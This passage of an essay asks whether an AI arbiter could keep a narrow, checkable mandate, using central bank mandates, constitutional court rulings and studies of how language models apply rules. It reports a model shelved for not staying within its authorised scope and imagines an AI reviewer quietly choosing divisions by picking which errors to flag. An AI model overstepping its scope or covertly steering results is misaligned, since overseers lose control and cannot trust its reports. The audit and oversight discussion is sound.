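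Carrying out a central bank's mandate takes several decisions. As van 't Klooster sets out, someone must first turn the legal goal into a figure, such as 2% inflation, and choose what the bank will control directly to reach it, usually a short-term interest rate. A committee then sets the rate at regular meetings, and the bank's traders lend, borrow, buy and sell until market rates follow. Legislatures generally write the goal and leave most of the rest to the bank.

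Three of the best-known mandates compare as follows:

| | Bank of England | European Central Bank (ECB) | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in law | Price stability, then the government's aims for growth and jobs | Price stability, then the EU's general economic policies | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, with no ranking |
| Who chooses the inflation figure | The government | The ECB | The Federal Reserve |
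| Current figure | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Regular reporting | An open letter to the Chancellor after a large miss | Hearings in the European Parliament | Hearings in Congress |

In Britain, unusually, the Chancellor defines "price stability" for the Bank of England every year. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must publicly explain why and say what the Bank will do about it.

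The ECB's treaty doesn't define price stability. The bank's own council defined it as inflation below 2% in 1998, as "below, but close to, 2%" in 2003, and as 2% in 2021. The treaty does not explicitly give the ECB the power to choose the definition, but van 't Klooster observes that hardly anyone objected when it set the earlier ones. The Federal Reserve also chose its own 2% inflation target, and it has no fixed figure for maximum employment. In 2020 it decided, without a vote in Congress, to let inflation run above 2% for a while after periods below it, and it dropped that policy in 2025, also without a vote.

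Even a precise target doesn't determine the interest rate. After the Brexit vote in 2016, the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target but decided against raising rates, arguing that this would put 250,000 people out of work. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, refused to let inflation rise after reunification, and a deep recession followed. Both banks wanted stable prices, but they made opposite choices about how many jobs to give up for them. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that when the Federal Reserve raises its rate by one percentage point, industrial production falls by 4.3% over two years, and prices respond only after those two years.

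Some laws limit a central bank's tools more tightly than its goals. Before the euro, the Bundesbank's law listed in detail which assets it could trade. The ECB's statute, by contrast, allows lending against "adequate" collateral without defining the term, and allows a two-thirds majority of the bank's council to adopt other methods.

### Does independence lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which compared scores for central bank independence in 16 rich countries with average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Growth and unemployment were no worse in the countries with independent banks.

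Later researchers used much larger samples than sixteen countries. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013. Their index of independence runs from 0 to 1 and covers the appointment of governors, control over policy, the bank's legal goals and limits on lending to the government. Greater independence was associated with lower inflation, especially in more democratic countries. But the index measures independence as written in law, and politicians may ignore the law.

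It is also hard to tell whether independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that countries where a powerful financial sector lobbies against inflation may get both an independent bank and low inflation. When he took this into account, independence had no effect of its own. Comparing a country before and after a reform helps, but governments may reform their central banks just when voters have lost patience with rising prices. Van ’t Klooster adds that independent banks have also made disastrous mistakes, such as the Reichsbank's contribution to Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s.

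If Posen is right, a law that made an AI arbiter independent wouldn't protect it for long unless powerful groups wanted it to succeed. Digital minds without votes or property would have little power to support it.

These studies also evaluate central banks by inflation, the only outcome specified in nearly all their mandates. A bank could control inflation very well and still move a great deal of wealth from one group to another.

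### Who gained when central banks bought bonds

After the 2008 financial crisis, short-term interest rates in many countries were close to zero, so central banks needed another way to encourage spending. They bought huge quantities of bonds, a policy known as quantitative easing. The ECB had spent €2.6 trillion on it by the end of 2018. Dietsch objected that the policy tends to benefit wealthier people, and van ’t Klooster notes that ownership of financial assets is concentrated among the top 5% of households.

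In Britain the gains were uneven in cash terms. Van 't Klooster cites estimates by Bunn, Pugh and Yeates (2018) that the wealth of the poorest tenth of households rose by £3,000, while the wealthiest tenth gained an average of £350,000. He attributes these gains to bond purchases, but the estimates also include the effect of cutting interest rates. Bunn, Pugh and Yeates found that the gains were broadly similar as a percentage of households' existing wealth, so standard measures of inequality changed little. Whether the policy favoured the rich depends partly on whether one counts pounds or percentages, and the Bank of England's mandate doesn't settle which to use.

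Defenders of the purchases argue that they also saved jobs, which poorer people are the most likely to lose in a recession. *How Does Monetary Policy Affect Income and Wealth Inequality?* (Lenza and Slacalek, 2018) found support for this in the euro area. It estimated that the ECB's purchases made incomes slightly more equal, because many of the people who found work came from poorer households. Wealth inequality barely changed, since rising share prices helped the rich while rising house prices helped households in the middle.

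In Denmark, by contrast, *Monetary Policy and Inequality* (Andersen et al., 2023) found that lower interest rates raised the incomes of richer households by a larger percentage than those of poorer ones, using records covering the whole population from 1987 to 2014. The study examined interest rates rather than bond purchases, so it doesn't directly contradict the euro-area result. But it shows that pointing to effects on jobs isn't enough to establish that easier money reduces inequality.

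A central bank's choice of bonds also affects who gets what. The company bonds the ECB bought included those of the luxury group LVMH, the airline Ryanair and an Austrian gambling company. It concentrated on oil and gas companies in Spain and Italy and on carmakers in Germany, and bought no bonds from renewable energy companies. Central banks usually try to be neutral by buying bonds roughly in proportion to what is on the market. Van 't Klooster objects that this reproduces the market's failures, such as generous funding for industries that emit a lot of carbon.

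The people who make these choices have similar backgrounds. Van 't Klooster cites data from 20 rich countries showing that 95% of central bank board members between 1950 and 2000 were men, and 47% had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy. Those who came from finance preferred higher interest rates than those who came from government. This difference is what one would expect if a mandate leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

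### The German court and the duty to weigh side effects

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether a central bank may ignore these effects. The case concerned the ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which euro-area central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly from governments. The EU's Court of Justice had already approved the programme. The German court still ruled, by seven votes to one, that the ECB had exceeded its powers, because it had not shown that it weighed the benefits for inflation against the economic side effects. The judges mentioned effects on savers, pension schemes, house prices, public debt and companies that might have failed without cheap credit.

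The court gave the ECB three months to show that the programme was proportionate, or the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part. The ECB supplied documents describing how it had weighed the effects, the German parliament said it was satisfied, and in 2021 the court declined to order anything more. The purchases continued throughout, so the case gave savers an explanation but did not change the policy.

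The ruling is a problem for anyone who wants a mandate to keep experts away from distribution. To compare a saver's loss with a worker's gain, the ECB would need some view of how much each matters, and the treaty doesn't supply one. Yet if it looked only at inflation, savers would lose just as much and nobody would have considered whether that was acceptable. Van 't Klooster thinks neither approach is satisfactory. Officials who care about inequality currently have to present their case in terms of price stability, and those who ignore inequality leave out something important. He suggests that legislators could add goals to the mandate and explain how to weigh them, or that governments could have more say over which tools the bank uses.

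An AI arbiter could face the same problem even with an exact mandate, such as the earlier one to give digital minds 30% of a country's computing power. It might be able to meet that mandate by running data centres either at night, which would make digital minds wait, or in the early evening, which would raise household electricity bills. The arbiter would have to decide which group to burden unless the legislature had anticipated the choice.

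### How consistently AI models apply written rules

An AI arbiter's mandate would probably be a written text. Developers already write texts of this kind, called "constitutions" or "model specifications", which set out principles for a model to follow, and use them in training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats these documents as statutes, which a model interprets when it judges whether a response complies. The paper finds that AI training has few equivalents of the precedent, appeals and accepted methods of interpretation that limit how far judges can disagree.

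Researchers adapted 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five models from other developers then judged whether responses in 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. A rule requiring responses to recognise a right to equality, "fair treatment" and protection against discrimination divided the models in over 85% of conversations. One disagreeing model was enough to count as a division, and many of the conversations probably had little to do with discrimination. Even so, this is the closest anyone has come to testing a mandate to be fair, and the models did not agree on what it required.

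Larger and more detailed rulebooks have similar problems. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models OpenAI's complete specification and had them judge whether various responses complied with it. Any two of the models agreed about 70% of the time, and the three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreements arose because the models interpreted the same words differently, and others because the specification contains conflicting principles. The three models judged all five of the OpenAI models tested to be in violation in 9.7% of the scenarios where those five models' answers differed most, compared with 0.7% where the answers were most alike.

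Using a single model would not solve the problem. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compared models' judgements about which of two responses a written principle favoured. Different models agreed on 72% of them, and the same model repeated its own earlier answer only 80.5% of the time. If an AI arbiter were this inconsistent, about one claimant in five could get a different ruling by submitting the same claim again. A developer could make the arbiter always give the same answer by removing the randomness, but claims that could have gone either way would then be settled by accident without anyone noticing.

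The wording of a mandate still has an effect. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics questions under four constitutions. Scores for justice and for respecting patients' autonomy changed the most, while scores for doing good were already high and hardly changed. No constitution improved every score. So whoever writes an AI arbiter's mandate could influence its idea of justice, but might make it worse at something else they wanted.

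Better drafting can also reduce disagreement. He and colleagues had one model interpret rules in twelve different ways, some narrow and some broad, and then rewrote five of the rules to bring the interpretations closer together. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all twelve readings agree, to 1, when they split evenly. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, average disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033. One dissenter in twelve would produce a score of roughly 0.413. The fair treatment rule was not among the five, so it is not known whether rewriting would reduce disagreement about it.

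Making a rule easier to agree on can also weaken it. One of the rules concerned torture and slavery. One version required a response to actively oppose them, while the other required it only to avoid condoning them. Interpreters find it easier to agree about the weaker duty, but a legislature might have wanted the stronger one.

### Can AI set interest rates?

Researchers have also tested AI at setting interest rates, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a program that Hinterlang and Tänzer trained in a simulated US economy based on data from 1987 to 2007. The score penalised the program for missing its goals on inflation and output. The simplest rule it learned reduced the total penalty by more than 35% compared with both standard formulas and the Federal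 Reserve's actual rates. That rule also kept inflation and output steadier in eleven other models of the economy.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI to pursue a precise goal, although real people might change their behaviour once they knew a program was setting rates. But Hinterlang and Tänzer had to decide how much inflation mattered relative to output before the program could learn anything, and US law leaves that decision to the Federal Reserve.

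Other researchers ask language models to play the members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) built an early version, and *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported 93.75% accuracy on meetings in 2023 and 2024. The committee holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so that would be 15 right out of 16. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) tested a different simulation on 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025. It did much less well, scoring 0.48 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

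The most thorough test so far is Kazinnik and Sinclair's *FOMC In Silico* (2026). They simulated 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, giving each simulated member a real member's biography and the economic data available at the time. The simulated committee came within a quarter of a percentage point of the real rate in 94% of meetings, though predicting no change every time would have achieved 88%. More impressively, it got the direction right in 92% of the 74 meetings where the rate changed. It was about as accurate after the underlying model's training data ended as before, which suggests it wasn't just reproducing memorized outcomes, but only 22 meetings fell in the later period.

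Kazinnik and Sinclair then used the simulation to test what moves interest rates. In an invented scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, they replaced four of the twelve members, first with people known for worrying most about inflation and then with people known for worrying most about jobs. By the end of the year, the two committees' rates were 1.68 percentage points apart. Changing the mandate had a much smaller effect. When they told the committee to pursue only low inflation during the price surge of 2021–22, rates were about 0.06 points higher per meeting than under the normal mandate.

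Comparing those two figures directly overstates the difference. The 1.68 points built up over four meetings in an invented scenario that set jobs against inflation, whereas the 0.06 is an average for single meetings in a period when both mandates may have called for similar rates. At the first meeting in the scenario, the two groups of replacements wanted rates only 0.37 points apart. The simulated members also held strong views partly because their instructions described them that way. The result is therefore tentative evidence about the real Federal Reserve, but it is direct evidence about language models, and it suggests that an AI's character could affect its decisions more than its mandate does.

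Language models may also respond to pressure that ought to be irrelevant. When the simulated members learned that the president was publicly demanding a cut of one percentage point, the rate they chose fell by about a tenth of a point, even though the demand contained no economic information. A public demand for a rise had a similar upward effect. An AI arbiter with this weakness would tend to favour whichever side applied more public pressure.

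Matching the Federal Reserve's decisions is also different from following its mandate. A simulation that predicts the committee well has learned how the committee usually trades jobs against inflation. An AI has no comparable record of good decisions about humans and digital minds to learn from.

### Could "divide fairly" be as checkable as "2% inflation"?

An inflation target is easy to check partly because reasonable ways of measuring inflation give similar results. In July 2025, for example, the four measures that Kazinnik and Sinclair list for the United States ranged from 2.6% to 2.9%.

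Reasonable measures of a fair division can differ much more. In a society of 100 humans and 900 digital minds copied from 100 originals, humans would receive 10% of the energy if every being got an equal share. They would receive 50% if each human got one portion and all the copies of an original shared one. Both rules treat everyone equally in some sense, and an arbiter told to "divide fairly" could choose either.

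A legislature could replace "fairly" with a target such as "humans receive 40% of the electricity supply each year, as measured by the national statistics office". In one respect, an arbiter's performance against this target would be easier to judge than a central bank's against an inflation target, because inflation depends on oil prices, wars and much else that the bank doesn't control. When inflation reached 11.1% in Britain in October 2022, the Bank of England had clearly missed its target, but people disagreed about how far it was to blame. An arbiter that controlled the electricity supply could attribute less of a missed target to outside causes.

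To test whether a proposed mandate was clear enough, the legislature could prepare several hundred disputes and keep them secret, including awkward ones about copies, paused minds and minds that run at ten times human speed. AI systems from different developers would decide every case several times, and so would panels of people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar comparison to find unclear definitions. It calls for models from different companies because related models share biases.

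The legislature would then compare how much the humans' total share changed when a different system applied the same text with how much it changed when the same system applied a different text. Suppose that, under the 40% mandate, every system gave humans between 39% and 41%, and that changing the figure to 35% lowered the humans' share by about five points under every system. The mandate would then mostly determine the humans' share. If one system gave humans 10% and another gave them 50% under a mandate to divide resources "fairly", the choice of system would matter more than the legislature's wording.

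"Divide fairly" would almost certainly fail this test. The 40% version might pass, but only because the legislature had already decided how much humans should get. A more ambitious mandate could set a formula that adjusted the shares as the population changed. It would have to state whether copies count separately and who decides when a copy has become a different individual. It would also need to guard against an owner running one digital mind as a hundred slow copies to claim a hundred shares.

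Even a mandate that passed could fail to achieve its purpose. He et al. acknowledge that getting interpreters to agree doesn't guarantee that they follow the rule-maker's intentions.

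## Can a narrow remit stay narrow? Constitutional courts

A legislature that found a workable mandate would still have to stop its arbiter from deciding other matters. Constitutional courts show how hard that can be. They apply some of the vaguest texts in law and usually have the final say on the limits of their own powers.

Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable and calls the country a social state, but it doesn't promise anyone a benefit payment. Bittner notes in *Human Dignity as a Matter of Legislative Consistency in an Ideal World* that the drafters of the dignity clause had Nazi crimes in mind and did not envisage a constitutional right to state benefits. Yet the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* found such a right by reading the two provisions together. The right entitles everyone in need to the means of physical existence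 and to a minimum of social, cultural and political life. The judges broke no rule, because the constitution required them to enforce its rights and left them to work out what those rights required.

Most independent bodies answer to someone who can tell them they have gone too far, as German judges told the ECB over its bond purchases. But a constitutional court usually has no court above it on questions of national constitutional law. In 1803 the US Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down acts of Congress, although the constitution does not expressly grant it. In 1973 India's Supreme Court held that it could void even constitutional amendments if they damaged the constitution's "basic structure".

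But sometimes a constitution itself gives judges a wide remit. South Africa's expressly includes rights to housing, health care, food, water and social security. Opponents had argued that courts could not enforce such rights. The Constitutional Court of South Africa replied that many civil and political rights affect the budget too, a point it repeated in *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000). Waldron would still object to judges having the final say on such matters, but South Africans had at least chosen to give it to them.

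### Four rulings about public money

Irene Grootboom and her neighbours lived near Cape Town in a settlement of shacks with no water, sewers or refuse collection. Some had waited seven years for low-cost housing. In 1998 they moved onto private land earmarked for such housing, and the owner got an order to evict them. The authorities evicted them a day early, at the start of winter, and bulldozed and burnt their homes. About 900 people, more than half of them children, then asked the courts for basic shelter until they could get permanent housing.

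The constitution requires the state to take "reasonable" measures, within its available resources, to achieve access to housing over time. The Constitutional Court held that the government's programme was unreasonable because it built permanent homes but made no provision for people in desperate need. It ordered the government to "devise, fund, implement and supervise" measures for them, according to ESCR-Net's *Government of the Republic of South Africa. & Ors v Grootboom*, a case summary from a network of human rights groups. The court said that a reasonable part of the housing budget should go to this relief, but left the amount to the government. The area around Cape Town alone was short of more than 100,000 homes, so even a modest entitlement for everyone would have been expensive.

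In *Grootboom v Government of the Republic of South Africa* (2000), the Constitutional Court of South Africa made only one specific order. After the government had offered to improve conditions on the site and failed to do so, the court ordered two of the authorities to provide basic sanitation, on terms both sides had agreed. The government adopted an emergency housing programme in 2004, but Irene Grootboom, after whom the case is named, was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

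Germany's 2010 case also concerned people with very little, including children whose family received €716.88 a month in benefits, according to ESCR-Net's *Hartz IV GFCC, Judgment of the First Senate of 09 February 2010*. They argued that the standard rates were too low to live on with dignity. At the start of 2005, a single adult received €345 a month and a child under 14 received €207, plus housing and heating costs. More than six million people depended on these benefits, so an extra €10 a month each would have cost over €700 million a year.

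In *Standard benefits paid according to the Second Book* (2010), the Bundesverfassungsgericht found that none of the amounts was obviously too low, but it declared the rates unconstitutional because the government could not justify how it had calculated them. Officials had started from what the poorest fifth of single households spent, which the court accepted. They then made deductions for furs and gliders without checking whether poor households bought any, and excluded education without giving a reason. They also set a child's rate at 60% of an adult's without studying what children need, so the rate left out the cost of schoolbooks.

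The claimants won their case, and the court gave parliament until the end of the year to recalculate the rates. In 2011 the rate for a single adult rose from €359 to €364 a month, and children gained some help with school and leisure costs. The court accepted the new rates in 2014.

Colombia's Constitutional Court went further in judgment T-760 of 2008. Any Colombian can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right through a *tutela*, an informal claim that the judge must decide within ten days. By 2008 people were filing more than 140,000 of these a year about health care, often because an insurer had refused or delayed a treatment. The court decided 22 such cases together, then ordered the government to fix the problems in the health system that kept causing them. The government had to update the list of treatments that insurers must cover and pay insurers faster. It also had to end a two-tier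 system in which poorer people with state-subsidised insurance were covered for much less than people with formal jobs.

T-760 included no estimate of what these reforms would cost, though the sums were large. By 2010 the state was paying insurers over $1 billion a year for treatments outside the official list. It had declared a "social emergency" in late 2009 to control the costs, but the court struck that down. The government merged the two packages by 2012. The number of health claims fell for a couple of years and then rose again, passing 200,000 in 2018.

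Poor people may not have gained most from this litigation. David Landau, in *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement* (2012), drew on Colombia to argue that individual claims mostly help the middle class, who are more likely to know their rights and to get a case before a judge. He thought orders to reform a whole system were more likely to reach the poor. *The Law's Majestic Equality?* (2014), by Daniel Brinks and Varun Gauri, found a similar pattern across four countries. It estimated that the poor were over-represented among those who benefited from litigation in India and South Africa, where rulings tended to apply to everyone in the same position, and slightly under-represented in Brazil and Indonesia. An AI arbiter that waited for claims could have the same bias, favouring the humans and digital minds with the best legal help.

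The case involving the largest sum was decided in Germany in November 2023. Parliament had authorised borrowing for the pandemic under an emergency exception to the constitution's debt limit. The government didn't need €60 billion of it, so in early 2022 parliament amended the 2021 budget to move that borrowing authority to a climate fund. Opposition Christian Democrat MPs challenged the transfer. The Federal Constitutional Court declared it void because parliament had not shown how the climate spending was connected to the pandemic, had kept emergency borrowing authority for use in later years, and had amended the 2021 budget after 2021 was over.

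The fund lost all €60 billion, although the judges didn't object to climate spending itself. The government then had to fill a gap of about €17 billion in its 2024 budget. It ended its subsidy for electric cars at a few days' notice and cut a tax break on farmers' diesel, and farmers drove tractors into Berlin in protest. In 2025 parliament amended the constitution to allow far more borrowing and promised the same climate fund €100 billion.

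### Checking a division without choosing it

An independent body can review how someone else divided resources, or it can divide them itself. Germany's 2010 ruling is the clearest example of a court trying only to review. The judges said they had no authority to set an amount based on their own assessments. They would check whether parliament had chosen a suitable method, gathered the right facts and followed the method at every stage, and they required parliament to disclose its calculations to make this possible.

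The judges still kept two ways to affect the sum directly. They could reject an amount that was evidently insufficient, and until parliament changed the law, they let people with an unavoidable, recurring special need claim extra money directly under the constitution, at the federal government's expense. In 2012 they used the first power for asylum seekers, whose cash benefits had not risen since 1993. The court found the benefits evidently insufficient and raised them by about half until parliament passed a new law. A court that reviews procedure can therefore end up setting an amount, though this one did so only when benefits fell below a low threshold, and only for a limited time.

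An AI could do similar work. Suppose a legislature gives digital minds 30% of an energy supply of 1,000 million units because there are one million of them and each needs 300 units. The AI finds that the official register lists 1.2 million. At 300 units each, they would need 36%, so the AI sends the calculation back to the legislature. The legislature could raise the share to 36%. It could also keep the share at 30% by deciding that each digital mind needs only 250 units, but it would have to publish evidence for that figure, which its opponents could dispute.

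This arrangement leaves the choice with elected politicians and makes it harder for them to hide a bad reason. But a very capable AI reviewer could probably find a mistake in any calculation. If it chose which calculations to send back based on their results, it would be choosing the division while appearing to check the arithmetic. The legislature could guard against this by requiring the AI to raise all its objections at once, allowing objections only to mistakes that would change a group's share by at least one percentage point, and limiting how many times the AI may send a division back.

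Reviewing procedure can also be a greater power than ruling on what people are entitled to. The 2023 ruling on whether parliament had followed the rules for borrowing moved more money than many rulings on entitlements. An AI that could void a budget for a procedural fault would need a rule about what happens next.

### How language models decide legal cases

An arbiter will stay within limits like these only if it follows the rules even when they lead to an unattractive result. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They repeated an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied whether the file made the defendant look sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. If judges only apply the law, precedent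 should affect their decisions and sympathy for the defendant should not.

GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. The human judges did nearly the opposite, responding to sympathy more than to precedent. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), which summarizes the work, describes attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and then told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

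Posner and Saran don't regard this as a success. They argue, in a passage quoted by the American bankruptcy judge Norton, that human judges' willingness to depart from a rule is a strength when following it would have bad results. They add that GPT-4o decided like a student, and that students are presumably worse judges than professionals. This second argument is weak because it assumes that the professional judges were right to be swayed in this case. The human sample was also small, with about eight judges for each version. And if the aim is only to keep an arbiter within its remit, a legislature may want rigidity.

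Their later work found the same pattern in a more complicated problem, deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture. The experiment counted any departure from the law as an error, but some departures may have been legitimate, since a broad legal standard gives a judge discretion that a precise rule doesn't.

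Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger study, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. They compared three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with lay people and with legal professionals, including judges. Humans balanced the rules against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the law when instructed to be just. Asking them to consider sympathy made them a little less rigid, so the tendency isn't quite as fixed as the first experiment suggested.

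An AI arbiter might keep to a rule about its remit, but a single line in its instructions could make it stop. Whoever can edit the instructions could widen the remit without changing the law. A legislature would therefore need to protect the instructions as carefully as the statute and publish every change to them.

Sympathy can sway models in some settings. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested for the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them, and found it was larger in models than in humans. Prestige influenced the models less than it influenced humans, though results varied between models and between runs. An arbiter with these biases might resist appeals to status but be easily swayed by a story of mistreatment, which both humans and digital minds could learn to tell.

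### Whether models agree on where a rule stops

Models that disagree about what a mandate requires may also disagree about where a remit ends. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine language models translate ten provisions of EU law into formal logic, then looked for cases where the nine versions gave different answers. The models split evenly on whether a provision banning certain uses of AI covers a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for the police. Legal commentators disagree about this too, so the models may have found a real ambiguity. But if the text defining an arbiter's powers were ambiguous in the same way, the extent of those powers would depend on which model was chosen.

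Models can also differ widely when the facts are simple. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five systems whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if they could fully compensate the other party. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. This was a request for advice, which leaves more room for a model's values than a ruling on what the law requires.

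Other studies found much more agreement. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), people disagreed with one another far more than models from different families did. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about whether behaviour was legally "reasonable", and the models' answers generally tracked the humans'. But Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes how a student named Chen put over 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and concluded that they don't currently interpret texts as people do. These results can all be true, because models may match people on everyday judgements such as reasonableness and still read a statute differently.

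Agreeing with judges doesn't make a decision right. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model's criminal sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and suggested that models can sentence more accurately. But if three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years, the average is 5, and a model that always gives 5 will be closer to it than any of them, whether or not 5 years is just. The model would be more predictable than the judges, which is useful at the edge of a remit, where people need to know in advance who will decide their case.

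### Overstepping a remit and being given a larger one

All these experiments concern cases already put before a model. An arbiter would also have to turn away cases it had no authority to decide and, if it controlled meters or data centres, avoid unauthorised actions.

There is recent evidence that advanced AI can fail at this. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). An AI agent's scope is the systems and actions its developer or user has permitted, so it isn't quite the same as a legal remit, but an arbiter that carried out its own rulings would need to respect both. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI caught the problem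 and held the model back, but a legislature couldn't assume that every developer would do the same.

Courts usually overstep in a published judgment, which people can read before anyone carries it out. An AI could overstep by acting, for instance by opening private records or cutting power to a building, and the harm might be done before anyone noticed. For an AI with this kind of power, technical limits on what it can reach probably matter more than good legal reasoning.

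A remit can also grow without the AI doing anything wrong. Suppose an AI settles disputes about computing time within an hour and draws few complaints, while the ordinary courts take a year over wage claims. People would ask the legislature to let the AI handle wage claims too, and later perhaps tenancies or inheritance. Each extension might be sensible, and the legislature would have approved them all. But after twenty years the AI could be deciding most of what matters to both groups, although nobody had proposed that it should.

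Something like this happened in Colombia, where judges came to shape health policy largely because people kept bringing them claims that insurers had refused. It may be starting with AI too. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most US federal judges use AI tools in some way, and one appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer didn't decide the case, and the judge disclosed that he had asked. Posner expects more judges to rely on AI without always admitting it.

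Rost notes that human institutions tend to expand their mandates beyond what their creators intended. He thinks a superintelligence would face "structural and unrelenting" pressure to take on more, because it would be better than any human institution at almost every task. Making the AI obedient would not remove this pressure, because some of it comes from the people who would benefit, and an obedient AI would accept the extra work.

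Asking other institutions to object when a body exceeds its remit may not help much. National parliaments in the EU can object that a draft law deals with something better left to individual countries. In 2012, twelve of them did so over a proposal on the right to strike. The European Commission withdrew it, but said the reason was a lack of political support. Rost cites research finding that the parliaments mostly objected to the proposal's merits, using a rule about remit to fight a policy they disliked. People are just as likely to raise no objection when an arbiter exceeds its remit in a way they like.

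### What would show that a remit holds

Auditors who hide test cases among an arbiter's real ones could include some that lie outside its remit. The most informative would be cases in which overstepping would prevent an obvious injustice. For example, an arbiter with authority only over energy might learn that a company was about to delete a digital mind in breach of a contract. It should report this to a court rather than use its control of the power supply to stop the company. The auditors should also include cases just inside the remit, since an arbiter could otherwise look well behaved by refusing everything difficult.

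A clean test record is limited evidence that an arbiter will stay within its remit. If an arbiter passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that is 0.1%, or up to 1,000 oversteps a year for an arbiter that handles a million cases a year. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real cases and that the AI can't tell them apart. Each new version of the model would need its own tests, because a good record for one version is little evidence about the next.

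Constitutional courts decide the limits of their own remit, but the arbiter should not. A separate human court could rule on disputes over those limits, and the record should show how often that court ruled against the arbiter and whether the arbiter complied.

Tracking growth that the legislature approves would require a different record, listing each extension of the remit, who asked for it and how legislators voted. Extensions could lapse after five years unless the legislature renewed them. An independent auditor could then compare the matters the arbiter decided in its first year with those it decides now, including any that officials no longer examine because they always accept its answer.

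## Can the power be taken back?

A legislature that finds its arbiter deciding too much, or deciding badly, will want some of the power back. It could overrule one decision, replace whoever makes the decisions, change the mandate, or abolish the body. How hard each of these is varies a good deal between institutions:

| | Overrule one decision | Replace members | Change the mandate | Abolish the body |
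|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | The Treasury can direct monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but Parliament must approve within 28 days | The Bank, with the Chancellor's consent, can remove a member who is unfit, bankrupt or absent for months | The Chancellor redefines "price stability" every year; a new goal takes an ordinary law | Ordinary law |
| Federal Reserve | Ordinary law, which the president can veto | The president can dismiss a governor for cause, after notice and a chance to respond, and courts can review the dismissal | Ordinary law | Ordinary law |
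| ECB | No politician can; EU judges can annul an unlawful decision | EU judges can remove a member of the executive board for serious misconduct or unfitness, if the ECB asks | Treaty change that all 27 member states ratify | Treaty change that all 27 member states ratify |
| Germany's constitutional court | Constitutional amendment by two-thirds of both chambers, unless the ruling rests on a principle nobody may amend, such as human dignity | Two-thirds of the court's own judges must agree to a dismissal | Constitutional amendment, within the same limits | Constitutional amendment, and perhaps not even then |
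| Canada's Supreme Court | Ordinary law, for some rights only, which lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it | Both houses of Parliament must ask for a judge's removal | To amend the Charter of Rights, Parliament and seven provinces with half the population | Parliament and all ten provinces |

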